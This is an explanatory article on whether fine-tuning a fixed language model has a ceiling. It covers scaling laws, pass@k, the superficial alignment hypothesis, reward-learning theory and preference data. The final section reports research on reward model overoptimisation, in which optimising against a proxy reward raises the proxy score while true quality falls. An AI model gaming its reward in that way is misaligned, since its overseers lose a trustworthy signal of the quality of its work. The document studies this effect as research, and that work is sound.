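# Does fine-tuning a fixed language model have a ceiling?

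## What fine-tuning, scaling and a ceiling mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, while an optimiser adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its prediction of each next token. The result is the base model. All later training is post-training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense. Developers use it to make the model answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems reliably.

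Someone who wants a better model can scale, which means pretraining a new base model with more parameters on more text. Or they can fine-tune their existing base model further, which usually costs far less. Many people think fine-tuning has a ceiling that scaling does not. Whether they are right depends heavily on which kind of ceiling they mean.

### The stages of training and how to measure them

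An example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how post-training can turn a fact the model already has into a usable answer. Two models complete the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's pretrained model, names George W. Bush but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and what kind of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

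Lambert divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on different text, which consists of example inputs paired with desired outputs. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that it shares its optimisation dynamics with pretraining and differs critically in the scale of the data. Preference tuning uses judgments that one answer is better than another. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model toward answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. The newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, each attempt is automatically marked right or wrong against a known answer or with a set of program tests,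 and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Two measurements recur in the debate. The first is pretraining loss, which measures how well the base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

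Pass@k describes performance on problems with checkable answers. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw a larger number n of answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of k answers contains no correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case of 200 samples with 50 correct. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.948. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, gives 0.944, and such shortcuts run consistently low.

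The choice of k matters for the ceiling question because pass@1 measures how dependable a model is, while pass@k at a large k measures what it can do given many attempts. Training can raise pass@1 a great deal without changing pass@k at large k. The model has then become better at producing answers it could already sometimes find, which researchers call sharpening. The room for sharpening depends on coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to good answers.

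### The argument for a ceiling

Set out in steps, the usual argument runs like this:

1. A model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining.
2. Tuning selects among things the base model can already do, and adds little.
3. Tuning data, such as human comparisons, worked answers and checkable problems, is scarce and expensive next to raw text.
4. So the gains from tuning any one base model shrink and eventually stop.
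5. A larger pretraining run keeps producing a better base model, which gives tuning more to select from.

Either the claim about selection or the claim about scarcity is enough to reach step 4, but they lead to different versions of it. If tuning only selects, more tuning data will not help, whereas if the data is merely scarce, the gains will resume as soon as somebody finds or makes more.

The argument from scarce data is easier to make. According to Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), one basic limit of current systems is that they remain highly data-inefficient at acquiring new knowledge from small, specialised bodies of text after pretraining. But another limit Yang lists, reliance on a finite stock of human-written text, also affects larger pretraining runs. On the benefit of those larger runs, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language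 Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the performance attainable after post-training rises consistently with pretraining compute, even though the raw scores of base models often do not.

The opening premise can be challenged. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) started with randomly initialized networks and, without any pretraining, fine-tuned them on about 3.2 million mathematics question-answer pairs or 2.6 million programming ones, using only supervised learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 74.4% of MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, on the first try. The same model solved 90.1% when it was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens before the same fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model without pretraining reached 43% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

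So a model can also learn such skills from tuning data, at least when that data is plentiful and closely resembles the test. How far this weakens the premise is less clear. Tuning sets of this kind often consist of answers distilled from other models, so some of the skill may still come from those models' pretraining. A network that has learned only competition mathematics is also much narrower than a language model.

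### Three senses of "ceiling"

People use "ceiling" for three different limits. The capacity limit is the set of functions that a network of a given size can compute, however it is trained. The data limit is what a model can learn from the available data. Ten thousand preference judgments contain limited information about what people want, however long one trains on them. The method limit is what a given training procedure can achieve on a realistic budget. For example, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts gets no successful examples from problems the model never solves, so it may fail to teach a skill that is well within the network's capacity.

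Fine-tuning does not lower a model's capacity limit. A developer who updates every parameter and has unlimited data is pretraining again, from an unusual starting point. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model whose pretraining contained only error-free mathematics solutions had not learned to correct errors. A post-training stage did not teach it to. Full fine-tuning worked only when it ran about as long as pretraining, which the paper calls "effectively continued pretraining". The network evidently had the capacity for the skill, but post-training is normally too short to teach it.

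For that reason, the capacity limit is rarely what stops a tuned model from improving, and it makes sense to check the data and the method first. The height of the ceiling also depends partly on how much training counts as "fine-tuning". According to Hassid and colleagues, post-training now uses up to hundreds of billions of tokens, as much as the entire pretraining of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

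### Whether scaling has no ceiling

The other half of the claim, that scaling escapes, can be checked against a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final pretraining loss L as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

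L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla law, named after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then built to test its conclusions. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training, so it measures the capacity limit in units of average next-token loss. B/D^β is the further loss from training on finite data for a finite number of steps, so it combines the data limit and the method limit.

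The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If N stays fixed while the amount of training text grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the loss settles at E + A/N^α. For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the middle term is 406.4/1,148 = 0.354 and the floor is 2.04. For 70 billion parameters, the middle term is 0.083 and the floor is 1.77. At best, the smaller model gives the right token a probability of about 13% on a typical guess, and the larger one about 17%.

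Loss approaches the floor slowly as the amount of training text grows. The 1-billion-parameter model has a predicted loss of 2.58 with 20 billion tokens, 2.33 with 200 billion and 2.19 with 2 trillion. The 70-billion-parameter model needs only about 230 billion tokens to reach 2.04, which the 1-billion-parameter model would not reach with any amount of text.

If D instead stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and N grows without limit, the loss also levels off, at E + B/D^β, or about 1.85. Scaling data or size alone therefore has a ceiling. Only raising both keeps the loss falling toward E, which is itself a floor. So the claim that scaling has no ceiling is true in a restricted sense, for a developer who can keep adding parameters and text together. The comparison is also lopsided, because it holds the parameters fixed for fine-tuning and lets them grow for scaling. Pretraining a model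 of fixed size has a limit too.

How firm are these floors? Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the constants fitted them badly. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents in print made matters worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training on repeated text, supplies a further fit for a different body of web text. Putting each set of constants into the floor formula gives:

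| Fit | E | Floor, 1 billion parameters | Floor, 70 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.17 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 2.22 | 1.95 | 0.27 |

The floors change by more than a tenth, but the gap between the two sizes hardly changes. Other quantities are much less stable. Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the large model's loss falls below the small model's floor after about 40 billion tokens instead of 230 billion.

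The shape of the formula is also open to revision. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that raising size and data together lowers the loss more than raising either alone, which a plain sum cannot represent. Their law, L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, still has a floor for a fixed size, at (A/N^α)^k + E. But on one large set of runs, the fitted E drops from 0.45 to 0.03. The researchers do not conclude that the loss can fall almost to zero, because none of their runs came near the point where it levels off.

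*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found something similar for the original form. For four published sets of runs, it compared curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. Far beyond the measured range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Every formula in this family includes a fixed-size floor. The measurements support the flattening but give little information about where it ends.

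Another reason not to read these numbers as a ceiling on tuning is that they describe average loss over broad text, which nobody fine-tunes a model to improve. Tuning can devote a fixed number of parameters to mathematics and let the model get worse at everything else. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter network tuned for mathematics solves three quarters of MATH-500.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

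*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the idea that tuning only selects from what a model already learned. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the paper's word for the later stages, teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Of these pairs, 750 came from community forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning or preference data.

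Human judges compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples.

That is striking for so little data, but the test suits the hypothesis, because judges who compare chat answers reward tone, layout and relevance, which a thousand good examples can convey. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested tasks with right and wrong answers. It trained one copy of a base model on 1,000 LIMA-style examples and other copies on 1,000 examples specific to a task, either grade-school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The copies with task-specific training did far better, so they had learned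 more than how to sound like an assistant.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for the open models Tülu 3 and OLMoE, made the broader reply in a 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert accepts that most of a model's potential comes from pretraining but objects to the word "superficial". The essay compares post-training to the adjustments a Formula 1 team makes during a season, which often improve the car more than the new chassis at the start of the year. The second version of OLMoE Instruct averaged 48 on benchmarks, up from 35 for the first, with most of the pretraining unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can also make a base model write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests.

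All of this is consistent with a ceiling, but the ceiling can be far above the base model, and a thousand chat examples are not enough to reach it. In 2025 the success of reinforcement learning looked to Lambert like "the ultimate endorsement" of the selection account, but the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book says the account will probably hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek's R1, an influential reasoning model, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and post-training has grown a great deal since.

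Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a quantity. The complexity of a task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ on it. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest such program when it may also use a given model's weights. Under these definitions, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with access to its weights. The program can be a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a small add-on to the weights, so results from all three kinds of adaptation can be compared on the same scale.

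A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo3 32B, an open model, to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which the unadapted base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With 151 kilobytes it reached 78.4%, and far larger programs hardly improved on that. The definition accommodates both sides of the earlier disagreement, because a task may need only a short program to reach 72% but a very long one to reach 95%. It also gives a usable definition of a ceiling on tuning, as the performance level beyond which the necessary program is too long for anyone to find with the resources they have.

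The researchers then compared checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. For Olmo3 7B, the best GSM8K score they could get was 1.1% from a randomly initialised copy and 67.6% from the pretrained copy. Reaching the best score from a pretrained checkpoint could take a long program, about 5 million bits for Olmo3 7B. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the score levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, program length beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. These results suggest, much as the hypothesis says, that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach them. However, the measured lengths are only upper bounds, because the true shortest program is uncomputable. The post-training data for both models also included GSM8K's training problems,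 which may account for part of the drop in program length.

Post-training also raised the best score for SmolLM3 on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, which fits the hypothesis less well. No program the researchers tried on the pretrained checkpoint, including those as large as the model, came close to 82.8%. Either their search missed a better program, or post-training added something to the model that was not already there to select.

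## What theory says a fixed model can learn from rewards

Experiments alone cannot easily settle whether post-training adds something new to a model, as it may have done for SmolLM3, so theorists have studied the question in models simple enough for proofs. They ask what reinforcement learning would do to a base model if it worked perfectly, and how many attempts it would need to reach that result. They find that perfect training has almost no ceiling and that the main limit is the number of attempts required.

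### The ideal tuned model

Developers who tune with rewards usually pursue two goals at once. They want high-scoring answers, and they want the model to stay close to the base model so that it keeps its general abilities. The usual measure of closeness is KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For a prompt x, a base model π₀ and a tuned model π, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words, take each answer the tuned model writes, ask how many times more likely it has become, and average the logarithm. Identical models have a divergence of zero. If the tuned model always gives one particular answer that the base model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

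Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of tuning directly on preference pairs, derives the solution in an appendix. The trick is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Up to a constant, the whole objective becomes −β times the divergence between π and one fixed distribution, so the best π is that distribution:

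π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a belief update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the base model is right 1% of the time. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct answer by exp(5), about 148, and the ideal tuned model is right 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it is right 99.6% of the time. If the base model is right only once in a million attempts, the ideal tuned model is right 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

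According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as β shrinks, the ideal model approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. The correct answers keep their relative proportions, so this is pure sharpening. The filtered model's divergence from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the base model's chance of being right. This is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million. If a developer caps the divergence, tuning therefore can't make correct answers dependable when they are too rare in the base model.

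An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies the base probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on the model's own attempts then has nothing to reinforce. But language models almost never produce an exact zero. They turn scores into token probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every answer some probability, the ideal tuned model does too.

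The base model can produce any text, so the claim that tuning only selects from what it can already produce rules out very little if taken literally. The claim is more useful when it is about how much sampling it takes to find a correct answer. According to *MInTRL* (2026), training with a finite number of sampled attempts behaves as if correct answers too rare to appear in the sample earned no reward.

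### The base model barrier

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the model's chance of giving a best answer. This is the expected number of attempts needed to get a best answer, so a lower figure means better coverage. The same figure limits how often best-of-N sampling fails. That method involves no training; it draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the coverage figure is C, the chance that none of the N answers is a best answer is at most C/N.

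Reinforcement learning has to do more, because the tuned model should succeed on a single try. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes what this requires in a simplified language model whose internal features stay frozen while the final linear layer learns. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k options for each token. The analysis assumes that some setting of the weights scores every correct next token above the other options by at least a margin γ. Training uses a form of policy gradient, a family of algorithms that make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for anything else.

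Consider the prompts on which the base model gives the correct response with probability (or likelihood) at least α. Raising that probability to 1 − ε takes about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors, where a query means checking one answer. The 1/α is the wait for a correct answer to appear, and the 1/ε is the price of making it reliable. With α and ε both at 1%, each contributes 100. With α at one in a million, waiting is nearly the whole cost.

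For a whole population of prompts, the number of queries that training needs depends on what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. The quantile at ε is the value that the base model's probability of giving the correct response falls below on a share ε of the prompts. If the quantile at 5% is 0.001, the base model is right at least once in a thousand attempts, on average, on all but 5% of prompts. Pushing the average error below ε takes a number of queries roughly proportional to one over the quantile at ε. On prompts where the base model is no better than blind guessing, the quantile is k^−N, so the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer, a limit called the base model barrier.

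Better algorithms do not remove this limit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns from outcome rewards can succeed with substantially fewer queries. A better pretraining method also cannot guarantee a usable quantile from the same labelled examples, unless there are enough of them for ordinary training to reach the target error by itself.

A reward for each step does remove the exponential. If a checker can verify after every token that the response is right so far, the worst-case count falls from about k^N to about N·k, again divided by γ². The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token after a correct beginning, which is a much weaker requirement than a reasonable chance of producing the whole response.

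A synthetic experiment showed both effects. The task had 128-token responses, 32 options per token and 32 clusters of prompts. On four of the clusters, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 training steps of 1,024 attempts each, the success rate on those four was still zero with outcome rewards but had risen with step rewards. The failure with outcome rewards was predictable, because the four clusters received about half a million attempts and, at the base model's success rate, the expected number of correct responses was less than one millionth. It is more informative that success on the other 28 clusters did not carry over to these four.

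In a real language model, tuning can change every layer, so practice on easy problems may build features that help with hard ones. The theorem excludes this possibility by freezing the features, which is probably the best reason not to apply its exponential result directly to a commercial model. The theorem also allows only one correct response, which makes its setting harder than real tasks, where a proof or a program can take many correct forms. However, it assumes a perfect step checker, which makes the setting easier.

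Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in real models by drawing 64 answers per MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model had the higher quantile over most of the range, but both were at zero on the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts will usually get no correct answers in 64, so the larger repeated-sampling tests are better evidence on this point.

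### A problem with 20 steps

The difference between outcome and step rewards is easiest to see in a small case. Take a problem that needs 20 correct steps in a row, each a choice between two options, and a model that picks correctly half the time. It gets the whole chain right with probability 0.5^20, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. If something checks each step and the model retries until it passes, each step takes two tries on average and the whole problem takes 40. The same calculation for better base models gives:

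| Chance of each step being right | Chance of all 20 being right | Attempts per success, outcome reward | Single-step tries per success, each step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 | 29 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 25 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 22 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 20 |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for outcome rewards to work with. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it solves the problem 82% of the time, a 71-fold improvement. This improvement is within the bound. Given 400 attempts, the base model would have found a correct answer with 99% probability. But a user who gets one attempt per question would still say that the tuned model can do something the base model could not.

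The table also shows why a modestly better base model can matter so much. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% looks like ordinary progress in pretraining, but it cuts the expected number of attempts needed for a first success by a factor of more than 800.

A model can know every step of a task and still fail to learn from rewards if it too rarely produces a complete solution. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports synthetic experiments in which outcome rewards improved only checkpoints that already produced some successful attempts. Other checkpoints began to produce successful attempts after training on supervised examples of how to combine the steps, and reinforcement learning then made large gains. The paper concludes that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities is ill-posed until one specifies what the base model can already do.

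Step rewards often bring new information into training. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward partial progress segment by segment, using one reference solution per task. On extremely hard mathematics problems, the model improved with segment rewards but not with outcome rewards. Because the method needs a worked solution to each problem, the gain comes partly from better data.

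### Search costs and failed searches

So far, the amount of checking and the amount of generating have risen and fallen together. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separates the two. Its model also learns only a linear layer, but the reward is a graded score that depends linearly on features of the answer. A mediocre score for one answer therefore gives information about others, and an algorithm that carefully chooses which answers to have scored can learn from few scores, even with a poor base model.

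Generation is another matter. Any algorithm that is sparing with scores, and that can reach the model only by sampling from it, needs in the worst case at least on the order of

min{ C_cov , exp(R_max/β) }

samples. C_cov is the largest factor by which the ideal tuned model raises the probability of any answer, and R_max is the highest possible reward. The exponential appears because the formula for the optimum never multiplies a probability by more than that. With R_max = 1 it is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05, so a looser tie to the base model permits larger changes and a costlier search.

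The proof uses a problem in which only one response, unknown to the algorithm, earns a high reward. The algorithm can try different weights until that response becomes likely, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or it can sample the base model about C_cov times until the response turns up. This is a method limit, because a few scores would be enough to learn from if the search could produce the right answers to score. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, the scores themselves limit learning, because every wrong answer earns zero and provides almost no information. Foster and colleagues also find that exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens, but this further requires that an ordinary token-by-token model can represent the ideal one.

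Good coverage at the start does not guarantee success either. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the base model finds the best answer at least one time in six, yet plain policy gradient still takes exponentially many steps. Early in training, the average reward rises at every step while the probability of the best answer collapses, because the model is moving toward answers that are good but not the best. Once that probability has collapsed, the training signal is almost gone, and the reward stays nearly flat for a long time. The result assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. A KL penalty toward the base model does not help, because a penalty weak enough to allow the improvement is too weak to stop the collapse in time.

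Their remedy is to measure the divergence from a recent copy of the model instead of the original, and to replace that copy periodically. Each round then makes a small, safe change, and the changes accumulate. For models with frozen features, Huang and colleagues prove that with this method the total number of samples and training steps depends on the base model's coverage, as one would hope. DeepSeek's training already included periodic replacement of the copy.

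*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes a related failure. When the network cannot represent the filtered base model exactly, a small β can concentrate it on fewer and fewer of the correct answers, so it loses variety that filtering should have kept. A reinforcement learning run may therefore stop improving because of a fault in its method, well before it exhausts the base model, and a plateau in a fitted training curve could reflect either cause.

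### Where coverage comes from

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on the logarithm in the loss, for why next-token prediction provides the coverage that efficient tuning may depend on. It defines a model's coverage profile as the share of responses in the pretraining distribution to which the model gives no more than 1/N of their true probability. When that share is small, best-of-N sampling with about N attempts does nearly as well as the pretraining distribution itself.

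If a model gives a response N times too little probability, its loss on that response is higher by about log N, or 6.9 for a factor of 1,000. A model that did this to many training responses would have a noticeably higher total loss than one that covered them. Minimising the loss therefore rules out such models, even though coverage isn't an explicit objective.

Average loss is an unreliable measure of coverage. Suppose a rare response never appears among n training examples and the model gives it a probability of zero. The expected loss is then infinite, but the model has probably failed to cover only about 1/n of the distribution. Loss summed over a response also grows with the response's length, whereas Chen and colleagues' bounds on coverage largely do not. In their graph-reasoning task, the model's divergence from the true distribution fell steadily through training while coverage sometimes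 got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N better than divergence did when N was large.

This qualifies the last step of the argument for a ceiling, that larger pretraining runs keep giving tuning more to select from. They usually should, but the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best one to tune. The principle also assumes that the pretraining text contains good answers, and the theorem gives no guarantee if it contains none. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a model that covers the data also covers correct answers, though it may need up to ten times as many samples to produce one.

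### Giving the model explicit states

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) proposes a way past the barrier that changes the model's input without changing the reward. A language model normally chooses its next move from the full record of its earlier moves. The paper proposes replacing that record with a Markov state, a description of the current position that contains everything relevant to the next decision. The number of possible records grows exponentially with length, so training may have to cover exponentially many situations. But many records lead to the same position, so a task may have far fewer Markov states.

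One toy example is a combination lock with ten positions. At each position, one action moves ahead and the other returns to the start. A small network that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its past actions had not reached the end after 800,000.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. One version saw the starting board and its own moves, and the other saw the current board. On Sudoku, the average success rates were close, at 93.5% with the move history and 97.1% with the current board. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they were 2.3% and 76.1%. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, they were 0.1% and 75.0%.

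Repeated sampling suggests that this was more than sharpening. Before reinforcement learning, the version that saw the board solved 11% of the Futoshiki puzzles at least once in 128 attempts, and afterwards 85%. The version with the move history went from 5% to 7%. The version that saw the board plausibly improved more because a success from one position helps with every other puzzle that passes through a similar position.

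The comparison is seriously limited because Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in text before moving. They ruled this out because models that reason in text tend to write out future boards. An ordinary reasoning model may therefore already have much of the benefit. The method also needed the true puzzle rules during training and a separately trained model to predict the next board at test time. A third version, which saw all past boards and moves, reached 57.4% on Sokoban and 44.4% on Futoshiki, so most of the gain came from seeing the board at all. Yuan and Xie expect the idea to extend to programming, where the state would be the current code and its error logs, but they tested it only on puzzles.

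### How many bits an attempt supplies

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a pessimistic estimate by counting information instead of attempts. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, and Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, a whole attempt supplies at most one bit. Attempts at hard reasoning problems run to more than 10,000 tokens, and attempts at long software tasks perhaps to a million. Reinforcement learning on these tasks therefore supplies at most 0.0001 to 0.000001 bits per token, some 30,000 to 3 million times less than pretraining.

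An attempt supplies at most one bit, and only when the success rate is 50%. At a 1% success rate, it supplies 0.08 bits on average. For the 20-step problem with even odds at each step, it supplies about 0.00002 bits. The correct sequence of 20 two-way choices contains 20 bits, so learning it at that rate takes roughly a million attempts, which matches the estimate from coverage. Checking each step supplies a full bit per try.

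Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that if each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same compute, a training run spends most of its compute at low success rates and gets as much information per sample as pretraining only near the end. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating an attempt token by token requires much more compute than processing existing text.

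Reinforcement learning works despite the limit on how much information rewards supply, and Ord's essay partly explains why. The limit doesn't measure how much the model learns, and some bits are more useful than others. Much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use, while knowing that a solution works is nearly always relevant to the task. A large gain can also take few bits, as with the program of about 4,000 bits that adapted Olmo3 32B to grade-school mathematics. At one bit each, a few thousand attempts could in principle supply that many, but training isn't guaranteed to find such a compact change.

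Inefficiency alone doesn't produce a ceiling either. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit throughout training, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep its slope. The curve would flatten only if the inefficiency worsened during training, which might happen if the remaining tasks kept getting longer.

Ord expects the shortage to limit mainly the range of tasks a model improves on. Reinforcement learning has often produced great skill at one task, as with DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games, but little transfer between tasks. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance, so progress on one benchmark used to signal progress on many untested tasks. If Ord is right, a heavily tuned model can keep improving on the tasks its developers train it for, but those gains will carry over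 less and less to other tasks.

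## How far preference data can take a model

The theorems so far assume a known, correct reward. No program can supply one for an essay or a reply to an upset customer, so developers have to learn it from human judgments, and they can afford only a limited number of these. Researchers have begun to measure how much improvement a given number of judgments allows. The gains shrink quickly as judgments accumulate, but nobody has found a point at which the gains must stop.

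### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to turn people's choices between two answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength s, a positive number, and assumes that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

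Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the human's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

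The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So comparisons show which answer to a question is better, but not which questions matter more to get right.

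Comparisons are also expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch each week. Teams expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

### Why too much optimisation backfires

A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimises against such an approximation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language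 model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
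- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

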